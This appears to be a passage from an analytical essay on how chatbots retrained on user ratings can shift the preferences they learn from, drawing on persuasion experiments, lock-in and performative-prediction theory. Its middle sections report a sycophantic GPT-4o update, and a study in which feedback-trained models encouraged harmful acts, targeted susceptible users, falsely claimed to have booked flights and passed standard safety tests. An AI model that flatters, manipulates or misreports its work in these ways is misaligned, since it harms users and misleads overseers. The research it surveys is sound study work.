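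Experiments can exclude more explanations, such as different samples, changed circumstances and existing trends, because chance decides who receives the treatment. *Do Party Positions Affect the Public's Policy Preferences?* describes an experiment in a representative German survey, in which randomly chosen respondents learned where the parties stood on a child care subsidy and on student aid for everyone. This moved some groups of party supporters towards their own party's position and also affected swing voters. These effects could still be due to information about the policies, since a voter may take her party's support as a sign that a policy will serve her interests.

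People often come to value an option more after choosing it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research on this effect and reports that it is most common when the original preference was weak or uncertain. The research mostly concerns a person's own choices, so it may not apply to someone who lost a vote. The paper also reviews evidence that the wording and order of questions change the answers, so a planner who surveys her members every month may influence what she is measuring.

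### From survey answers to transition probabilities

Even if a study has correctly measured the effect of a decision, the planner can't always turn it into transition probabilities. Surveys of different people each year show only the net change in support. Suppose support rises from 50% to 55% in a year. Two very different groups could produce this result:

| | Few people switch | Many people switch |
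|---|---|---|
| Opponents who become supporters each year | 10% | 50% |
| Supporters who become opponents each year | 0% | 40% |
| Support after one year | 55% | 55% |
| Support after two years | 59.5% | 55.5% |
| Support in the long run | 100% | 55.6% |

A panel can tell these groups apart, but accidental wrong answers can look like changes in preference. Suppose nobody changes their mind, but everyone has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer by accident in each survey. Then 18% of people will give different answers in two surveys, and a planner might conclude that 18% had switched. A third survey would help distinguish accidents from real changes. If the differences are only accidents, 18% will also differ between the first and third surveys. If 18% of each side really switches between one survey and the next, about 30% will.

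The planner also has to know how members would react to alternatives that the group has never chosen. Other groups may have chosen them, but perhaps because their members were different from this group's. An organisation like MoveOn could get better evidence by announcing a campaign to a random part of its membership first and then comparing those members with the rest. This would measure only the reaction to the announcement, not the effects of the campaign's success or failure.

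This evidence can guide the design of a transition model. On average, people seem to move towards a political system they have lived under for a long time, at least if it works well. They can also move away from a decision, especially after bad experiences or perhaps when outsiders impose it. The effects of regimes build up over years or decades, whereas news of a party's position can change people's answers within a single survey. Differences between groups are large, which supports Parkes and Procaccia's idea of sorting members into types. But many of these differences come from people's past, so a decision today may change someone's type as well as her ranking.

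These effects are hard to generalize to other decisions. East Germany's government changed schools, newspapers, jobs and incomes all at once and kept those changes in place for forty years, so no one can say how much of the effect came from any one policy. Even within Germany, how fast views converged on one question after reunification did not predict how fast they would converge on another. The gap in views on the state narrowed at first, but East Germans' more egalitarian views on the roles of men and women showed no sign of converging with those of West Germans.

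### How a small error can reverse the best policy

A case with two states shows how much depends on these numbers. The members of a group either oppose y or favour it. The planner chooses between x and y every month:

| Members | Choice | Reward | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose y | x | 6 | Oppose y |
| Oppose y | y | 2 | Favour y with probability p, otherwise still oppose it |
| Favour y | x | 0 | Favour y |
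| Favour y | y | 10 | Favour y |

With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing x forever is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 if members start out opposed. Once they favour y, choosing it forever is worth 100. The value V of choosing y from the start therefore satisfies

V = 2 + 0.9 × [p × 100 + (1 − p) × V]

so V = (2 + 90p) / (0.1 + 0.9p). This is more than 60 only if p is above 1/9, or about 11.1%.

| Monthly chance that members come round (p) | Value of choosing y | Best choice |
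|---|---|---|
| 8% | 53.5 | x |
| 10% | 57.9 | x |
| 12% | 61.5 | y |
| 14% | 64.6 | y |

If the true probability is 10% and the planner's estimate is 12%, she picks the wrong policy. Even 1,000 independent observations may not be enough to prevent this, because an estimate of 12% would still have a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14%, which includes the probability at which the best policy changes. Thousands of people may answer a survey about a reform, but their answers are far from independent if they all react to the same events.

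In this case the mistake does little harm. The planner gets 57.9 instead of 60, because the two policies are almost equally good near the point where the best choice changes. An error of the same size can do much more harm when the planner is patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, x forever is worth 600, and y is better whenever p is above about 1%. A planner who estimates p at 2% values y at about 732. If the true probability is zero, y is worth only 200, so the group loses two thirds of what it could have had because of an error of two percentage points.

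A survey could easily produce such an error. Suppose all the members oppose y and always will, but 2% of answers are wrong by accident. After a trial month of y, 2% of those who had said they opposed it will say they favour it. In a comparison group that kept x, 2% would also seem to switch, but without such a group the planner may take 2% as her estimate of p. She then chooses y and waits for the members to change their minds. If they react as one group, she learns little at first from their continued opposition, because even with a true monthly chance of 2%, there would be a 30% probability that they still opposed y after five years.

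## Evidence that AI systems change the preferences they are trained on

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences, such as which of two replies a person likes better or whether a user gives a reply a thumbs-up. If the chatbots also change what people prefer, the change is endogenous, and a developer who retrains on new ratings is in a similar position to the planner in a social choice MDP. This feedback loop has five links, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

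| Link | Best evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot changes its users' views | Randomised experiments | Real people |
| The change lasts | One follow-up after 5 to 10 months | Real people |
| Users change in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel out | Indirect signs in chat records, and a simulation | Real and simulated |
| The change appears in later preference data | No direct measurement; an experiment on judging faces comes closest | Real people |
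| Developers train the next model on those data | One company's account of an update, and training experiments | Real and simulated |

### Persuasion and writing assistance

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the first link with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

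The AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the proposal relative to the control group. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to about 50 words and made them wait a minute and a half, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely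 tell when a partner's claims were false.

Much of the change may therefore reflect new beliefs, true or false, rather than a change in taste. Where a belief is false, correcting it later could undo the change.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system increased the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

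All these systems had instructions to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually don't have. Writing assistants are closer to everyday use, because they only suggest how a sentence might continue. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

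*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and warnings about possible bias made little difference, according to a Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Scientific American reports that even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the assistant's position. They can't have persuaded themselves by writing the suggestions down, so reading them must have been enough.

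Here too, the researchers chose the assistant's bias. The experiments show that a biased assistant can influence people, but they don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are.

### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people re-rated the proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

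About a seventh of the original change in attitudes therefore remained. This change was probably real, since participants had little reason to please the researchers so long afterwards. But the follow-up was not part of the original research plan, and it measured the effect of a single conversation, whereas many people use chatbots every week.

Repeated conversations could move a user much further than a single one. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month for ten months, it lost about 17% a month. If a chatbot moved a user one point in the same direction every month and the effects added up, the total just after each conversation would approach 1 / 0.174, or about 5.7 points. Both assumptions are guesses. The effect may instead have dropped quickly and levelled off, in which case the remainder could last much longer, and a user may respond less to arguments she has heard before.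 Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

### Whether the changes cancel out

A lasting change in individuals doesn't necessarily change the group's average. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate a policy at 40 and half at 60. The chatbot could push everyone the same way, or it could agree with each user and so strengthen whatever view that user already holds:

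| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Everyone moves 5 points towards the policy | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| Everyone becomes 5 points more extreme | 35 | 65 | 50 |

In the last row, every user has changed as much as in the row above, but a developer who looks only at the average would see no change.

The persuasion and co-writing experiments can't show which pattern is more common, because the researchers chose which way each system would push. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that if many people use the same biased model, their views could all shift in the same direction. No study seems to have measured the combined effect of a widely used chatbot on its users' preferences.

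*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question indirectly. It proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people and learn them again, until a population settles on a false belief that is hard to dislodge. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, 100 users and a chatbot estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes her own measurements and receives the chatbot's estimate, while the chatbot receives the users' estimates. The users don't realise that the chatbot's estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice.

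Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. One unit of confidence from one user adds λ₁ to the chatbot's confidence, which then adds λ₁ × λ₂ to that of each of the 100 users, or 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ in total. If both weights are 0.2, this total is 4, so old evidence quadruples each time around the loop and soon outweighs new measurements. If both are 0.05, it is ¼, and old evidence fades. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users never settle on the true value if this total is above 1, and always do otherwise.

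The paper calls this a weak condition, since with 100 users both weights need only be above 0.1. But the condition is weak only if the chatbot adds up its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/100 and the number equals λ₂, so the group locks in only if users trust the chatbot more than themselves. The model also concerns a quantity with a true value, which most preferences lack.

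In the simulation, copies of a small language model played 100 people, and another copy played an authority that summarised their views and showed them the summary. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one extreme. However, the simulation involved no retraining, and the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority. Real people may trust such an authority less or consult other sources.

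To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a public record of chats on a site that offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. If newer models feed users' own ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when the site switches to a newer version. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study.

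The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data. If it gives fuller answers, for example, users may ask fewer follow-up questions, and their messages may become less varied even though their values stay the same. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments.

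### From changed views to preference data

To test the fourth link, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot, keep others away from it, and later ask both groups to rate the same replies. No published study seems to have done this with preferences.

A change in someone's views may never affect their ratings. Someone who has come to support a policy may still prefer a balanced reply about it, and many ratings are of replies about unrelated topics, such as computer code or recipes. Ratings can also change even if nobody's views do. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like flattering replies and half dislike them. If half of those who dislike flattery stop using the chatbot, the share of users who like flattery rises from 50% to 67%. The way a developer asks about preferences can also affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people expressed different preferences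 depending on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

An experiment about faces comes closest to showing the whole process, from training on people's responses to changing them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed 50 people sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of people then did the task, seeing the classifier's answer after giving their own. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time before seeing any of the classifier's answers. While working with the classifier, they gave "more sad" as their first answer 56% of the time on average,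 and 61% of the time by the last round.

The second group's answers carried the first model's bias, and a developer might collect answers like these for the next model. The bias didn't grow when people replaced the classifier in the chain.

Glickman and Sharot also explain why the classifier exaggerated the bias. When they trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the tilt exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, because the more common answer is the best guess when the pictures give no useful information. Preference data are also noisy, so a model that always gives the more likely answer could exaggerate even a small lasting change in people's views, while a model that reproduced the proportions in its data would not.

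This experiment covered only one round of the feedback loop, since nobody trained another classifier on the second group's answers. The task also had a correct answer, the actual average of the faces, and people may defer to a machine more readily about what they saw than about what they want.

### Training on users' approval

Developers train models on their users' ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it used in training. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been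 limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is direct evidence that ratings from real users can change a widely used model within one update. People may have enjoyed agreement all along, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT had changed what those users liked. A model that agrees with everyone also makes it more likely that each user will move further in her own direction, as in the last row of the table about averages.

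The company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should make momentary flattery less rewarding. But a system that optimizes for long-term satisfaction can also gain by changing what satisfies people, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when approval has much more influence on training. They took a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly let it talk to simulated users and retrained it on the users' ratings. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When it failed to book a flight, it claimed to have succeeded.

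In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful advice, while still advising nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, the model stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them.

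In one set of simulations, the model could influence users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the model's later replies higher, so the model learned to leave out the risks. It thus raised its ratings by changing what users did. But Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to react this way, and they call the set-up unrealistic. Every conversation also began with a new user, so no changed preferences carried over into the next round of training. In longer conversations, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

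The researchers did not test real users, because repeatedly releasing such models would be expensive and possibly unethical. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce if some people reward it, but not how many people would reward it.

### Users who push back

Real users don't always go along with a chatbot. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained about GPT-4o's flattery after the April update. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), one person was annoyed by a writing assistant's suggestions because they differed from her opinion, and a trained writer was angry that the suggestions almost never went where he wanted. Others came to trust the assistant when it agreed with them. In the experiment with faces, when the classifier disagreed with people, they kept their own answer about two thirds of the time.

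Retraining can correct the model and weaken the loop if annoyed users give a thumbs-down. But if they leave instead, the remaining ratings come from people the model suits, and its developer may conclude that everyone is satisfied. Users also have to notice the influence to resist it. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious, but according to Particle.news, most people in the 2026 co-writing experiments considered the biased suggestions reasonable.

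A company with many users could measure the missing links directly. It could keep a random group on an older model while other users get the newer one, ask both groups some months later to rate the same replies, and train a separate copy of the next model on each group's ratings. Any difference between the groups' ratings would measure the fourth link, and comparing the two copies would show whether that difference survives training. If the newer model had raised the share of people who prefer one kind of reply from 50% to 51%, the company would need about 39,000 independent ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

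## Repeated AI retraining as a dynamic social choice problem

Each part of a social choice MDP has a counterpart when a developer repeatedly retrains a chatbot on people's ratings:

| Social choice MDP | Retraining |
|---|---|
| State: the preference profile | The distribution of preferences among users and raters |
| Action: the winning alternative | The model the developer releases |
| Transition model | The effect of using that model on what people prefer |
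| Reward | Whatever the developer counts as success, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings |
| Policy | The procedure that turns ratings into the next model |

In Parkes and Procaccia's model, the planner sees the whole preference profile, whereas an AI developer sees only a sample of it, drawn from the people who gave ratings and the replies they happened to see.

Their planner also uses a transition model to look ahead, whereas a developer who fits each new model to the latest ratings does not. In MDP terms, the developer still follows a policy, but a short-sighted one. How well it does depends on how strongly people respond to each new model. A branch of machine-learning theory called performative prediction studies this dependence.

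### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges him more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with settings θ is in use. Retraining then means choosing

θ(t + 1) = the settings with the lowest average error on D(θ(t))

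A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data it would produce.

The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest error can differ, as in this simplified version of their coin example. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.75, because publishing it makes the chance 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75. But a forecast of 0.833 has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188). It is further from the true chance, which is now 0.767, but it makes the coin more predictable. A developer who minimises error after people have responded can likewise gain by making people's preferences easier to predict.

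To apply this to preferences, let a be the warmth of a chatbot's tone, where 0 is strictly neutral. People who use a chatbot with warmth a come to want warmth 1 + 0.5a. The developer starts with a neutral chatbot, whose users want 1, and each retraining matches what people currently want. The warmth of successive models is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. At 2, people want 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so they are content and retraining changes nothing.

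The gap the developer measures between what people want and what they have shrinks with each retraining, from 0.5 after the first to 0.25 and then 0.125. But the first retrained model exactly matches what people wanted at the start, and every later one is a worse match. The final model is twice as warm as they first wanted, so it is as far from their original wish as the neutral chatbot was.

If people want 1 + b × a, the result depends on b, the strength of their response:

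| Response b | First four retrained models | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | 10 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Never settles |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Never settles |

A real chatbot's warmth has a limit, so a response of 1 or more would push it to the top of the scale. Near 1, small differences in the response greatly change the end point. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the end point from 2 to 10.

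Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures that sensitivity and γ and β describe the curvature of the error function. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, which agrees with the table.

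### Strong responses

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines retraining when the data respond strongly to the deployed model. In Hardt's basic model, the data are the sum of a stable signal s, which doesn't depend on the deployed model, and b times the deployed model. The stable point is s / (1 − b), and there is none when b = 1. When b = 1.2 and s = 1, the formula gives −5, but retraining moves away from that point.

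Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions, of a kind that machine-learning engineers already use for other reasons. With a penalty of size δ, each retraining gives

new model = (s + b × old model) / (1 + δ)

For a positive response, this converges to s / (1 + δ − b) whenever b is below 1 + δ. If δ equals b, the limit is s, which is what people wanted before the chatbot influenced them. With s = 1 and b = 1.2, the chatbot then stays at 1 while its users want 2.2, so the developer follows the users' original preference but leaves them permanently dissatisfied.

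Hardt proves that when a model has several features, the penalised model ends up with them in the same proportions as in the stable signal if people respond equally strongly to all of them. Otherwise the proportions change. Suppose people originally want 1 unit each of warmth and accuracy, and their responses are 0.5 for warmth and 0 for accuracy. With a penalty of 0.5, the chatbot settles at 1 for warmth and 0.67 for accuracy, instead of the equal amounts people originally wanted.

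A developer can estimate b from three successive models. In the example, b = (1.75 − 1.5) / (1.5 − 1) = 0.5, and the stable signal is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Hardt points out that the developer could then skip the remaining rounds and go directly to the stable point. That saves time, but it also brings people to a preference of 2 sooner, without anyone having asked whether they should reach it.

The estimate assumes that s and b stay the same, and Hardt accepts that the calculation fails if the effects vary over time. Suppose the chatbot has no influence and fashion alone moves people's wishes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75. The developer would release the same three models and wrongly infer a response of 0.5. A developer's own record therefore can't distinguish exogenous from endogenous change.

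### Why new ratings may not end lock-in

Collecting fresh ratings can fail to cure lock-in because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will use his new ratings to favor more of them.

Their appendix covers a system that makes a new plan at every step and judges it by the person's current outlook. This system leaves Bob alone if he has his natural outlook and keeps him a believer if he is one. The results are better for Derek, the would-be poet, because the system encourages him while he is ambitious and stops when he becomes unhappy. In their example, his ambition then returns, so the system starts encouraging him again.

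That system always has the person's current ratings, while a developer collects them at intervals. Suppose Bob has a 5% chance each month of recovering by himself, and a chatbot trained on a believer's ratings persuades him again a month later. If the developer retrains on Bob's ratings every month, his first recovery shows up in them after 20 months on average, and the next model doesn't persuade him again. If she collects ratings once a year, they show a recovery only if it happened in the month she collects them, so she has to wait 20 years on average to see one.

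With many users like Bob, even monthly retraining fails if the developer trains one model for everybody and follows the majority. At any time, about 5% of these users have their natural outlook and the other 95% believe the theories, so the model shows everyone the theories forever.

### Remedies in numbers

Several remedies are easy to compare in the example with warmth. In the table, people again want 1 + b × a, and the developer either retrains as before or changes one thing:

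| Remedy | Long-run warmth if b = 0.5 | Long-run warmth if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Never settles |
| Take half the training data from before the first release | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Add a penalty of 0.5 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Train on the data from all rounds equally | 2, but more slowly | Never settles, but grows more slowly |
| Don't let people's wishes move more than 0.3 from where they began | 0.6 | 0.25 |

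Including preferences recorded before release reduces the chatbot's influence on its own training target. If half the data comes from before release, the developer matches 1 + 0.25a instead of 1 + 0.5a. But the early data also resists changes that the chatbot didn't cause. If the chatbot has no influence and people's desired warmth rises from 1 to 3 for other reasons, the same mixture leaves the warmth at 2.

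*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies anchoring when users' current preferences depend partly on their earlier ones. In each round, users choose among a model's outputs, the developer trains the next model on their choices, and users' preferences then move part of the way towards the new model's average output. Wei and colleagues prove that if the choices are the only training data, any kind of output with a large enough initial lead eventually drives out the rest, and users come to want nothing else. They call this "winner lock-in".

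Adding enough fixed reference data leads to the same result from every starting point. Take two opposite kinds of output, x and y, with users choosing between two outputs at a time and the parameter τ, which says how reliably they pick the one they like better, set to 1. If the reference data contain x and y equally, solving the equations gives:

| Reference data in the training mixture | Long-run share of x if x starts ahead | Long-run share of x if y starts ahead |
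|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 93% | 7% |
| 25% | 76% | 24% |
| More than a third | 50% | 50% |

So a little reference data preserves some variety, but the early leader still wins. The general proof requires much more reference data than this case does. It shows that one round can magnify a difference between two models by a factor of at most 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)), about 139 here. By that bound alone, reference data would have to make up more than 99% of the mixture to guarantee a single end point.

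The reference data also determine the end point. If 70% of them are x and they make up half the mixture, the long-run share of x is 79%. Whoever chooses the reference data therefore has great influence over what users will later want, which is why Wei and colleagues offer an efficient method for choosing data that preserve a given level of diversity. Their model assumes that all users share one preference, so it offers no way to choose reference data for people who disagree.

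When preferences drift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, a developer can give recent ratings more weight. The chatbot then responds faster to real changes, but also to its own influence. Giving all rounds equal weight slows both responses. If b = −1, the warmth then stops alternating between 1 and 0 and stays at 0.5 from the second retraining on. If b = 1, it passes 5 only at the 83rd retraining, instead of reaching 5 at the fifth.

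*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a developer who retrains and then picks at random among her successive models approaches stability, however people respond to them. Stability means only that the model fits the data it produces, so the final warmth of 2 in the first example is also stable.

To distinguish influence from drift, the developer can keep a randomly chosen group of people on the first retrained model, which has warmth 1, and move everyone else to a model with warmth 1.5. If the chatbot is changing people's preferences, the first group will still want 1.5 and the second will come to want 1.75. If fashion is changing them, both groups will come to want 1.75.

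People in the two groups also talk to each other. If the comparison group picks up 40% of the other group's shift, the developer sees a difference of 0.15 instead of 0.25 and estimates b at 0.3. She then expects the warmth to settle at 1.43, but it will settle at 2.

Repeated public consultations face the same problem. If a developer asks the public how warm a chatbot should be, and the average answer rises from 1 to 1.5 in a year, she has learned what people want now but not why the average rose. To find out, she would have to ask the same questions each time, record which models people had been using, and include people who use none.

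Kanwal and Tran propose two limits on how far an AI system may move a person's preferences. Both use the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. This distance must stay below a maximum at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget.

Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as controlling the speed of change, but their formula measures how far a person is from the baseline, not from where that person was one step earlier. In the example with b = 0.5, successive releases move people's wishes by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so a limit of 0.6 on the change per release would never stop the developer. The distances from the baseline are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so Kanwal and Tran's limit, also set at 0.6, would stop the developer at the second release.

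The budget is stricter than it looks because it counts a lasting change again at every step. A permanent shift of 0.1 uses up a budget of 2 after 20 steps. If a tutor taught someone to enjoy mathematics, that change would keep using up the budget for as long as it lasted. The limit at each step can also be strict. In the table, a maximum of 0.3 prevents the chatbot from ever becoming as warm as people wanted at the start.

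To make retraining fair over time, a developer could record whose wishes earlier releases met and give more weight to those who had lost, as perpetual voting rules do. Taking turns works better for choosing restaurants than for training chatbots, though, because few people want a tone that changes with every release. The developer could instead treat each feature as a separate decision, so that one group gets its way on tone and another on the length of replies. The developer would still need to check whether a satisfied minority got what it originally wanted or adapted to what the majority chose.

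### Controlling how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence are part of a larger proposal, which they call constructive alignment. A developer would control how a system changes people's preferences, as well as asking whether it satisfies them. The state in their model includes a person's preferences, her beliefs and the outside world. They also distinguish what an AI system does from how its designers present choices and ask for feedback, since both can change what people want.

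Preferences in this model have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to lasting values. The system seeks to improve people's well-being, subject to limited influence and four other requirements:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set these layers against each other, for example by encouraging someone to earn more for his family's sake until he never sees them.
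- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should approve of the whole course of events at the end.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement alone offers little protection. In the warmth example, people end up wanting exactly what they have, so once they like a warmth of 2, they would probably approve of how that came about. Relying on their approval has the same weakness as judging Bob's conversion by the views of the believer he becomes.

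Epistemic integrity is more useful because nobody has to decide which preferences should count. A developer could test whether people who use a chatbot become worse at answering factual questions. Since persuasive chatbots seem to work largely by supplying claims, some of them false, the test could detect much of the harmful influence. But it wouldn't detect a chatbot that used only true statements, or one that made people want more warmth without changing any belief.

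Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the layers, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They concede that not intervening is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They also say the problems become harder with many users, who affect each other. A limit on a group's average preference would also miss individual changes that cancel out.

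### How well the models fit

The models assume knowledge that developers don't have. Carroll and colleagues note that a developer would have to learn how preferences change, and that it is hard to know what would have happened without the system. If everyone reacts to the same few releases, the developer has only a few observations of how the whole population responds, no matter how many ratings she collects.

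The set of possible models is also enormous. Just twenty models can be ranked in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways, and Parkes and Procaccia's theorems assume that the number of alternatives stays constant as the group grows. A developer can simplify the problem by describing models with a few features, such as warmth, but she then learns nothing about changes in preferences that those features leave out.

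Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer releases it. This assumption fails if people remember earlier models. Suppose each person's wish moves only halfway towards 1 + 0.5a after a release. People who have come to want 2 and then get a chatbot with warmth 1 will want 1.75 at first, while people who have only ever used that chatbot want 1.5. Including people's current wishes in the state accounts for this difference, and if the developer keeps the warmth at 1, both groups eventually want 1.5. If some changes are permanent, though, returning to an old model doesn't restore the old preferences.

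Several developers may also retrain at once. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses conditions under which repeated retraining by several parties converges to a single stable equilibrium. A small example shows how those conditions can fail even if each developer seems safe alone. Suppose two developers start with neutral chatbots, and each one's users want

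1 + 0.5 × own chatbot's warmth + 0.3 × the other chatbot's warmth

Both chatbots then settle at 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, instead of 2. If the 0.3 were 0.6, they would never settle. Neither developer could discover this from her own records, because the two models rise together and she would attribute the whole response to her own model.

Developers can also affect each other directly if they train on each other's outputs. Vojnović analyzes a network of AI models that have fixed preferences and adapt to one another. A faulty model can determine the result for an arbitrarily large network if the others give it enough weight, so having many developers does not by itself prevent this.

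Changes in who gives the ratings can look like changes in preferences. Suppose half the ratings come from paid raters who don't use the chatbot and always want a warmth of 1, and the other half from users who want 1 + 0.5a, where a is the chatbot's current warmth. The paid raters keep the warmth down, and it settles at 1.33. If the developer cuts the paid raters' share to a fifth to save money, it settles at 1.67, although neither group responds any differently.

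A developer can learn how people change only by changing some of them. Suppose she wants to know whether b is 0.5 or 1.2, and individual wishes have a standard deviation of 1. If she makes the chatbot warmer by a full unit for a test group, she needs about 32 people in that group and 32 in a comparison group to have an 80% chance of telling the two values apart. If she raises the warmth by only a tenth of a unit, she affects each person less but needs about 3,200 people in each group, a hundred times as many.

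People can consent to such a trial in advance, but they can't know then what their new preferences would be like, and the trial itself may cause their approval afterwards. Experiments are easier to justify when people have asked for the change and can undo it, as with help with a study habit. But the results may not apply to changes that people didn't ask for, which are the ones a developer most needs to understand.

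### Calculating an end point and choosing one

Suppose the developer has solved all these problems and knows for certain that people want 1 + 0.5a. She can calculate where any training procedure will end, how quickly, and how much early data would keep the warmth below a chosen level. The level she should choose still depends on whose wishes count:

| Aim | Best warmth |
|---|---|
| Match what people want after using the chatbot | 2 |
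| Match what they wanted before | 1 |
| Minimise the sum of the squared distances from both | 1.2 |
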